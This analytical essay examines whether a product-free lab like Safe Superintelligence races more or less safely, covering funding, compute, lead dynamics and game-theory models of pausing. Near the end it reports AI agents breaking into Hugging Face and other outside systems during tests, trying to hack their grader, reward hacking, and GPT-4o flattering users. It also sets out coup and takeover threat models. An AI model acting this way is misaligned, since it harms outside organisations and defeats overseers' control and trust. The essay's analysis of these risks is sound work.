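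Data on retention are scarce and mostly cover companies with products. SignalFire, a venture firm that tracks technology workers' careers, estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits stayed at least two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. It collected these figures before Meta's job offers that summer. Meta could afford to pay more than Anthropic but kept a smaller share of its recruits. Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously could explain its lead, but so could the rapid rise in the value of its shares.

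Competition for researchers could also discourage a lab from cutting safety work. Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI over its treatment of safety. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) recruits people to build superintelligence safely, and some of them might leave if it cut its tests to save time. The risk of losing researchers protects safety work only if those who care about safety are hard to replace and can see what the lab is doing.

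Competition for researchers doesn't depend on having customers. When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time and was too new to have fallen behind other labs.

### Nvidia's investment in SSI

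SSI got its first large supply of chips when it was ten months old and had shown the public no results. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had invested. That week Alphabet also announced that its cloud business would sell SSI access to Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Investors and suppliers may have seen some of SSI's research in private, but Sutskever's reputation probably mattered more to them than anything the company had done.

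By July 2026, results seem to have mattered more. Nvidia (2026) announced a long-term partnership and an investment that would give SSI access to Vera Rubin, its newest computing platform. Nvidia wrote that it did so after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

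Neither Nvidia nor SSI disclosed how much Nvidia invested. Seetharaman (2026) reported in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* that a person who knew about the deal put it at $5 billion. eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI* also quotes an estimate of "multiple billions". SSI's total funding is also unclear. Globes gives $7 billion, including Nvidia's money. But 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) ("Jensen Huang bets heavily on Ilya") reports that the data company PitchBook had already counted $7 billion before Nvidia's money arrived. In that case the total could be $12 billion.

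Nvidia looked at SSI's research before making the deal, which supports the claim that suppliers want signs of progress. SSI needed something to show when it wanted a bigger computer, but a private demonstration was enough. It didn't have to release a model or publish a paper, so its need for chips didn't force it into the market. Seetharaman reported that the deal came together within weeks, which leaves open whether SSI had been working toward it or sought it only after its experiments succeeded.

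Nvidia may not care how fast SSI moves. Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals* (2026) describes PitchBook research which found that Nvidia invests in several competing labs because it doesn't care which of them wins as long as they buy its chips. Globes expects Nvidia to get its investment back through SSI's chip purchases. Nvidia can therefore profit from a lab that comes second or third. Nvidia was also competing with Google for SSI's business, which should have made it easier for SSI to get chips on terms it liked.

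Nvidia still gains when labs use more compute, and the announcement doesn't set any of the new compute aside for safety. SSI also commits to sharing its ideas about the future of AI to help Nvidia improve its computers. Nvidia sells those computers to SSI's rivals too, so it can speed up every competitor without favoring any of them.

Thinking Machines Lab kept its access to chips after losing people. In March 2026, two months after OpenAI hired away co-founders, Nvidia made a significant investment in the lab and agreed to supply it with enough Vera Rubin systems to use at least one gigawatt of electricity. The lab agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026). It had a product by then, which may have reassured Nvidia, but the departures didn't start the downward spiral that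 the argument about inputs predicts.

The Information (2025) reported that Ben Horowitz named SSI and Thinking Machines Lab among a small group of start-ups that need huge compute contracts. His venture firm, a16z, has invested in both. These start-ups can't easily choose to grow slowly on their own income, because any income from customers would be small next to the cost of the chips. Each large expansion requires a new agreement with somebody outside the lab.

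### Customers bring in money but use up chips

SSI is small next to the companies it hopes to overtake. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Both figures come from a securities filing cited in Fortune's November article *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in as much as SSI has raised in total in about 38 days by the lower estimate of SSI's funding ($7 billion), or about 65 days by the higher one ($12 billion).

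Sutskever thinks such comparisons exaggerate the gap. He told Patel in 2025, when SSI had raised $3 billion, that other companies need much of their compute to serve customers, that they also need salespeople and engineers, and that their researchers spend time on product features. He argued that this leaves a much smaller difference in what they can devote to research. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI's total funding. Sutskever answered that large labs divide their research compute among many projects, so no single idea gets all of it.

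His argument about compute is easy to put into numbers. If SSI spends all its compute on research and a rival spends a fraction r, then

gap in research compute = r × gap in total compute.

The table applies this to an imaginary rival with 20 times SSI's compute, using estimates of real companies' research shares. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects these estimates from Anthropic's filing and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The Anthropic figures include free users and the company's own use of its models, so its true research shares could be lower.

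| Company and period | Share of compute spending that goes to research | Gap in research compute, if the total gap is 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% | 15 to 1 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% | 10 to 1 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 62% or more, including free users and internal use | About 12 to 1 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 73% or more, including free users and internal use | About 15 to 1 |

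Sutskever is right that the gap shrinks, but in these examples it never shrinks by much more than half. His argument was also weaker for Anthropic in 2026 than in 2025, because paying customers used a smaller share of its compute.

Customers also help labs pay for chips, both through the revenue they bring in and by attracting investors. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and projects about $9 billion for 2025, even though research's share of compute spending fell from three quarters to a half. OpenAI then committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If half of that goes to research, OpenAI will spend more than twice as much on research compute in one year as SSI has ever raised, by the highest estimate.

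Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research, much of it to find out what works. A lab that already knows what works could build a similar model for a fraction of the original cost, so SSI might need much less compute than OpenAI if Sutskever's idea is right. But a larger lab that learned the idea could make the same savings and apply far more chips to it. This gives SSI a reason to keep its research secret and to move quickly once it has a result, before somebody else finds the same thing.

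### Safety or speed

A lab without customers can put the compute they would have used into safety research or into making its models more capable sooner. Gan's second paper, a companion to the race model, gives an idea of how much this choice matters. It models a single lab that starts with the same risk as the racing labs and the same split of compute (50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers). It compares taking compute for extra safety research from customers with taking it from capability research.

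Taking compute from customers doesn't change the schedule for capability research, but customers get less service. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but the lab finishes later and customers wait longer for better models. Gan finds that taking compute from customers usually does less harm at first, provided they can use all the compute freed when capability research ends. If they couldn't use it, some compute should come from capability research as well. The same is true if a lab already uses more than about 64 percent of its compute for capability research, because moving a little of it then causes less delay.

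SSI has no customers, so the loss to customers that limits safety research in Gan's model doesn't apply to it. In one of Gan's cases, which is close to SSI's position, customers keep only 4 percent of the compute, safety research gets 46 percent, and capability research stays at 50. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 31 percent without any delay. When Gan lets customers keep more, putting over a third of the compute into safety at the start and less later cuts the risk to 51 percent, compared with 58 percent for a constant share with the same loss to customers. Early safety research is worth more because it protects the lab from then on.

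The lab could instead use the same compute to speed up research. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute it gets, so raising the research share from 50 to 95 percent makes research about 38 percent faster at any given level of capability and date (√(0.95/0.5) ≈ 1.38). The takeoff period then ends after a little under 15 months instead of 18. This seems a poor choice when the same compute could have more than halved the danger, but a lab that thinks a rival is three months ahead might make it anyway.

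These figures assume the same 75 percent risk as the race model, and Gan's lab faces no rival that responds to its choices. They also assume that the lab has the same total compute with or without customers. The compute SSI frees by not serving customers comes out of a much smaller supply, and careful research at a small lab wouldn't make larger labs' models safer unless the small lab shared what it learned.

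How a lab divides its compute between safety and capability work probably depends on what it has to show at its next funding round. If investors want a more capable model, compute will tend to go to capability work, since a lab without revenue can't ignore them for long. The lab would have more freedom if investors accepted evidence of better safety as progress. Safety and capability work can also overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and researchers can honestly describe the same experiment as either kind of work. Gan notes that this overlap makes it hard for outsiders to enforce a minimum share for safety, even if they can see how a lab uses its chips.

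A public commitment would at least give outsiders something to check. According to Gan, Anthropic has reported that it used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety during one week in 2026. SSI hasn't published a figure, so outsiders can't tell whether having no customers has led it to do more safety research than Anthropic or only to run more experiments.

### Renting a rival's researchers

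Labs now also use their chips to run AI agents that do part of the research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

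SSI could afford to rent this much help. Globes reports that it has over 50 employees, and $2,400 a day per person for 50 people over 250 working days comes to $30 million a year, less than half a percent of $7 billion. But the leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. A small lab that rents, as Mirendil already does, is likely to have weaker agents than its rivals and has to send parts of its research to a competitor's computers.

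A lab as secretive as SSI would probably prefer to use its own model, which gives it a reason to train one capable enough to be useful early on, even if it never intends to release it. It would then rely on that model internally while its safety research was still under way.

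## How much it is worth to be first

When AI agents do part of a lab's research, each better model also improves that research. The lab with the best model might then improve fastest, and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody could catch up. That would make the race winner-take-all, unless rivals could copy each advance soon enough to stay close.

### From a lead of months to a decisive advantage

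Nick Bostrom, one of Armstrong's co-authors on the race model, gave the best-known version of the winner-take-all argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Whether any project gets one depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a leader who is two months ahead will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts many years, several projects will go through it at the same time. A takeoff of several months could go either way. Gan's contest term gives a lead less weight than Bostrom's fast case does, since a three-month lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by only about 25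 percent.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) considered who would hold power after different kinds of takeoff. AI could speed up its own progress by improving AI software, designing better chips, or helping to build more of them. New software can go into use almost immediately, but chip designs take longer and factories can take years. A takeoff driven by software alone would concentrate power the most, because one company could run it on chips it already had. If the takeoff also needed new chips and factories, suppliers in several countries would share the gains.

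Their organisation, Forethought, also describes how a lead could become political power. In its paper *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, senior people in an AI project gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gather power until they can stage a coup. Gaining power this way doesn't involve customers. A lab that keeps its models to itself would have exclusive access from the start, whether or not its founders wanted to use it to gain power.

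Some people close to the leading labs expect a lead to last. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI that helps make smarter AI could give the United States a durable advantage over China. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage". Both were writing about countries, and a company might not be allowed to keep such an advantage.

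### How quickly rivals catch up

So far, leads have been short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best models that companies offer only as a service. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models had similar delays at release, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

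Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability, and its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a larger gap on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the secret tests may better show how far the followers have caught up.

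| Comparison of open-weight and closed models | Gap |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 6 months |
| General capability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
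| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

These gaps are evidence against a winner-take-all prize, and they fit Sutskever's remark that rivals soon match each advance. The newsletter Interconnects describes the result as "perpetual catch-up", in which the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open ones follow. Being ahead is valuable in such a market, but a lab stays ahead only if each new model also beats its rivals' models.

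However, the figures may not apply to a lab that releases nothing. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Imitators can also learn a lot from a public model by training their own models on its answers, which they couldn't do with a model SSI had never released. SSI's lead could therefore last longer than a seller's, which would make being first worth more to SSI.

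Secrets can still get out. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that the leading labs treated security "as an afterthought" and were making it easy for China to take their most important ideas. Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, and an idea that lets a model learn from far less data might be simple enough for one person to remember. A small lab has fewer people who could leave with such an idea, but it probably also has a smaller staff to protect it from a determined intelligence agency.

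### Why three months can still matter

Even if one AI lab stays exactly three months behind another, the difference in ability can become enormous. Suppose the leading lab needs 12 months to make its first major improvement, and each improvement lets its agents make the next one in half the time. The next ones take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on. The second lab follows the same path but starts three months later.

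| Months since the leader started | Improvements the leader has made | Improvements the follower has made | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 23.25 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 23.8 | 7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

In the first row, the follower has nearly matched the leader. Less than a year later, the leader is four major improvements ahead, although neither lab has made a mistake and the follower is still exactly three months behind. Progress can't speed up forever, because chips, electricity and experiments limit it. The follower would catch up three months after the leader reached those limits, unless the leader had used its lead to stop the follower.

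Even when progress is steadily exponential, a fixed lag matters more at a higher growth rate. In their 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the length of tasks models can complete, largely in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Mozilla had used a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, so its figure of 4.4 months for the lag meant that the leader could do tasks 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would mean tasks about 2.3 times as long.

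### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A short doubling time shows that models are improving quickly, but not that AI is the cause. Labs have also been buying more chips and hiring more people. A lead grows as it does in the example only if the leader's models are helping it make better models.

The most direct evidence comes from the evaluator METR, which had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed researchers and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the index they relied on most in public, growth was 1.9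 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times when they included models from all developers. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers", so readers can't check METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. The redactions suggest that Anthropic considers its lead valuable and thinks rivals could use what it knows to catch up.

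The speed-up is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration is much clearer in the models Anthropic uses internally. SSI and its rivals can't see each other's internal models, so each may be guessing at how far behind it is.

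Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Better models come from more compute and better software. If compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so in a simple model their work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas are also running out sooner, which leads Cotra to a very uncertain guess of about ten times today. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If the speed-up keeps compounding, Cotra's simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

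A small lead might not compound like that. Kwa, also of METR, explains why a lab can produce much more code without speeding up its research by the same amount, since other kinds of work can hold researchers back. Choosing a research direction may be one of them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to decide what is worth trying, a lab with slightly better agents will work somewhat faster, but probably not fast enough to pull far ahead of every other lab.

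Google has given different impressions of how much AI speeds up its AI research. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said on November 29 that recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) was a major factor in the quality of recent models and the speed of their release.

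Both statements could be true. AI may do a large share of the work while progress stays on its old trend, because each new gain takes more work than the last. Google also has some reason to be modest about acceleration in a safety report, where acceleration would be a warning sign, and less modest in an interview with a newspaper that investors read. Together with METR's findings, the statements make it likely that AI is speeding up at least part of the leading labs' research. But they don't show that one lab is pulling away from the others. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026, after a year in which Anthropic's progress had supposedly doubled.

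### What a leader could do with its lead

Even a large lead in ability is worth little unless the lab can turn it into money or power before rivals catch up. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A lab with a superhuman AI chemist could design a drug in an afternoon, but a three-month lead would leave little time for patients to take it, doctors to measure the results and a regulator to approve it.

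Being first could bring military power quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. The paper also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such plans even if a superintelligence had made them, and others who expect spies to make any advantage brief. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it did not take over the world.

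Slow adoption is a better argument against economic dominance than against the seizure of power that Forethought describes. Hacking and propaganda don't require factories or a regulator's approval, and an AI far better than people at both might do a great deal in three months. Nobody has measured how much, so a winner-take-all outcome remains possible even though the measured leads are short.

A government that expected a lab to build AGI first would probably intervene. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. If a state took over the leading lab, the owners might get compensation and the founders might get jobs, but the state would control most of the gains. Investors in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) would then have less reason to want it to be first. Its founders might hurry anyway if they feared that a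 hostile state would build AGI first.

### When racing is in a player's own interest

Winning is also worth something only if it is safe. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) combine the value of first place with the harm from a shared catastrophe. They model two states that each choose to race or to pause, and the same formulas can describe two labs. A state or lab that pauses takes every precaution and moves more slowly, but it can still win.

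| Variable | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | How far one player is ahead in capability | 0 |
| W | How much less second place is worth than first, from 0 (no less) to 1 (second gets nothing) | 1 |
| C | How bad uncontrolled superintelligence is, compared with a gain of 1 from winning safely | 3 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty, which makes a lead less decisive | 0.1 |
| s | Chance that the winner's AI is safe | 1 if the winner paused, 0.85 if it raced |

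A player gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the winner, whichever player it is, loses control of its AI. Two level players who make the same choice each win half the time. If only one races, it gains an advantage of 0.15, equal to the cut in its safety level, and wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)), or about 82 percent.

Suppose C is 3, so a catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good. If both players pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A player that races against a pausing rival expects only 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33, because the extra danger outweighs the extra chance of winning. The table shows the expected payoff for each combination.

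| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The player pauses** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **The player races** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

As in Fudenberg and Koh's example, both players are better off at the slower pace, but each chooses that pace only if it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues call this a "Trust" world.

Two thresholds decide whether the players are in such a world. Let B be (1 − s)/σ, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both do the same thing. A player pauses alongside a pausing rival if

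C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and it pauses even though its rival is racing if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

In the worked case, players who are level always race if their fear of a catastrophe is below about 1.6, and always pause if it is above about 8.9. If second place is worth 0.3 instead of nothing (W = 0.7), the lower threshold falls to about 0.8, so the players can agree to pause when they fear a catastrophe only half as much.

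Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent risk from surveys of AI researchers, whose results vary widely. Their players also choose only once, whereas real labs can pause, watch their rivals and start again. The exact thresholds therefore mean little, but a real lab's willingness to pause still depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with coming second.

### Second place for a lab with no products

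Each player's thresholds depend on what second place is worth to that player, so the formulas also work when the two labs are of different kinds. Suppose a company with subscribers would keep half the value of winning if it came second (W = 0.5), and a lab without products would keep nothing (W = 1). The table gives the value of C above which each would pause, with the other variables unchanged.

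| Lab | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company with products, level with its rival | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Product-free lab, level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Product-free lab, behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Product-free lab, ahead by 0.2 | Always | 1.4 |

Two companies with products could agree to pause if both put C at 1.2. If a product-free lab replaced one of them, it would race even if its rival paused, and the remaining company would then race too. If both put C at 5, the company would pause whatever its rival did, and the product-free lab would then pause too. A lab with no products to fall back on is therefore more dangerous when people think a catastrophe would be only moderately worse than losing. It is also much harder to persuade to pause when it is behind, as SSI was when it started.

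SSI's founders may have a much higher C than in these examples. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone might consider that a hundred times worse than another lab's success, and would then pause in every row of the table. An investor who thinks only about money can't lose more than the investment, so their C could be close to zero. SSI's behavior may depend on whether its founders or its investors make the decision.

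SSI might also find a buyer if it came second, as Meta's interest in 2025 suggests. If SSI expected to sell for 30 percent of the value of winning, W would be 0.7 in the model, which would lower both thresholds by about a third or more. But a buyer might pay less after a rival had built superintelligence, since the rival's AI could do the work of SSI's researchers. A possible sale is worth most to SSI if followers catch up, and could be worth almost nothing if the winner takes all.

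SSI's promise to sell only safe superintelligence gives it a different reason to slow down. A company that sells models along the way has already earned something if its final system turns out to be too dangerous to use. SSI would have nothing to sell, so reaching superintelligence a month earlier is worth little to it unless the system is safe. This incentive helps only if SSI judges the danger correctly. Suppose SSI is level with a rival that has paused, and cutting precautions would speed it up by as much as in the worked case. If SSI believed the risk was 15 percent, it would prefer to pause as well when C was above 1.6, but if it believed the risk was 2 percent, C would have to be above 18.

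## What launches, customers and rules do to safety margins

A lab's estimate of how dangerous its model is depends partly on how long the lab spends testing it. Companies that sell AI have sometimes shortened these tests to meet a launch date, which is the kind of pressure SSI's founders wanted to escape. But the same companies have loosened their safety rules because of what rivals might do, and some of their most alarming accidents involved models they hadn't released. A lab without products has no launch dates to meet, but it also has no customers, who can make a company more careful, and it falls outside most laws written for AI developers.

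### Tests cut short before a launch

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could see and hold spoken conversations. The Washington Post reported that July that the safety team had squeezed a new set of tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google's annual developer conference, which began the day after the launch, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. An analysis after the launch found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's standards allowed.

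In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of a later model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This is probably true, since a computer can run thousands of tests at once, but automated tests find only problems that someone thought to look for.

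These are the clearest cases of product competition reducing a safety margin. In the first, OpenAI was competing with Google for attention and users, but SSI has no users to compete for. SSI's closest equivalent to a launch is a demonstration for investors. Its deal with Nvidia came together within weeks, so researchers may well have had to hurry, but a hurried private demonstration doesn't expose millions of people to an untested model.

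### Safety policies that make allowances for rivals

AI companies also publish policies stating which safeguards they will put in place before their models reach certain levels of danger. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and that lowering the requirements won't meaningfully add to the danger. It must also announce the change publicly, and it promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

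In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In a 2024 revision, it added in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally and separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

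Anthropic was earning billions by then, so it may also have had commercial reasons. But its argument applies equally to a lab with no revenue. Founders who think they are more careful than their rivals can always reason that stopping would leave the field to somebody worse. OpenAI's founders reasoned much the same way about Google when they had nothing to sell.

SSI can't trigger OpenAI's exception, which applies only when a competitor releases something. Anthropic's reasoning depends on how careful it believes its competitors are, and SSI has given it very little evidence to judge by. SSI has published no comparable policy. Its promise to keep safety ahead contains no exception for rivals, which makes it stricter on paper than either company's policy, but nobody outside SSI could tell if the lab made an exception in practice.

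### Accidents before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

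OpenAI had not released the models responsible (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*), so no customer was using them when the incident happened. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four similar cases in which Anthropic's models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident of its own.

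Competition may still have contributed to the break-in. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 29 New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives might have done this to keep a product on schedule, to stay ahead of a rival, or because they didn't believe the warnings. Giving up products would remove only the first of these reasons.

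Part of the cause is technical. Labs train agents by rewarding them for passing tests, and Mills explains that a more capable agent is better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. SSI would have this problem too if it trained its models by trial and error. The problem might be worse at SSI, because Sutskever expects superintelligence to learn by doing real jobs, where a mistake affects people outside the lab.

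| Case | Main pressure | Would a lab without products avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| One week of tests for GPT-4o, 2024 | A launch date | Yes |
| Less than a week for some testers of o3, 2025 | A launch date | Yes, though it could rush the tests before internal use |
| OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases, 2025 | Rivals | No |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone, 2026 | Rivals | No |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 2026 | Unclear; no launch was needed | No |
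| Test incidents at Anthropic and Meta, 2026 | Unclear; no launch was needed | No |

Counting the rows wouldn't show how much of the danger comes from launches, because journalists and former employees watch launches closely, while a lab can skip an internal test without anyone hearing of it. Unlike the other cases, the two policy changes show what the companies were prepared to do, not what they did. Still, of the damage done outside a lab, what alarmed Amodei most came from a model in testing, and a lab with no customers has to test its models too.

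### What customers do for safety

Economists generally expect customers to make companies more careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when it sold no products, set out the conditions for this. The company has to know how safe its product is. Customers have to know too, either before they buy it or after seeing the harm it does, and they have to prefer safer products enough to pay more for them. Unsafe products then reduce the company's sales and damage its reputation, and may bring lawsuits or new regulations.

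Askell and colleagues doubted that these incentives would be strong enough for AI. Customers can't inspect the software that flies an aeroplane, and they would find it even harder to judge a complex AI model. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. They give the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. A company has little commercial reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless the law makes it pay. The break-in at Hugging Face was this kind of harm, since OpenAI's agents attacked an outside organisation.

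Customers can help a lab find faults quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter people and agree with almost anything they wrote. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its automated tests had not detected the problem. Some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because people who tried it liked it. A lab that showed its models to nobody might have taken much longer to find the fault.

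However, customers had also helped cause it. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of its training that had limited flattery. When the company replaced GPT-4o with a new model that August, so many users complained that OpenAI brought it back for subscribers within about a day. Customers evidently don't always prefer the safer product. SSI has no customers rating its models, so it has no reason to train a model to flatter people.

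Lawsuits have also had some effect. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls. Liability is supposed to prompt changes like this, but the lawsuit came only after someone had died, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

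Customers also want AI that does what they ask. A business won't pay for an agent that deletes its files, so a company that sells agents has to make them follow instructions. This work isn't part of the safety margin, but customers pay for it, and some of what researchers learn could help control more powerful systems.

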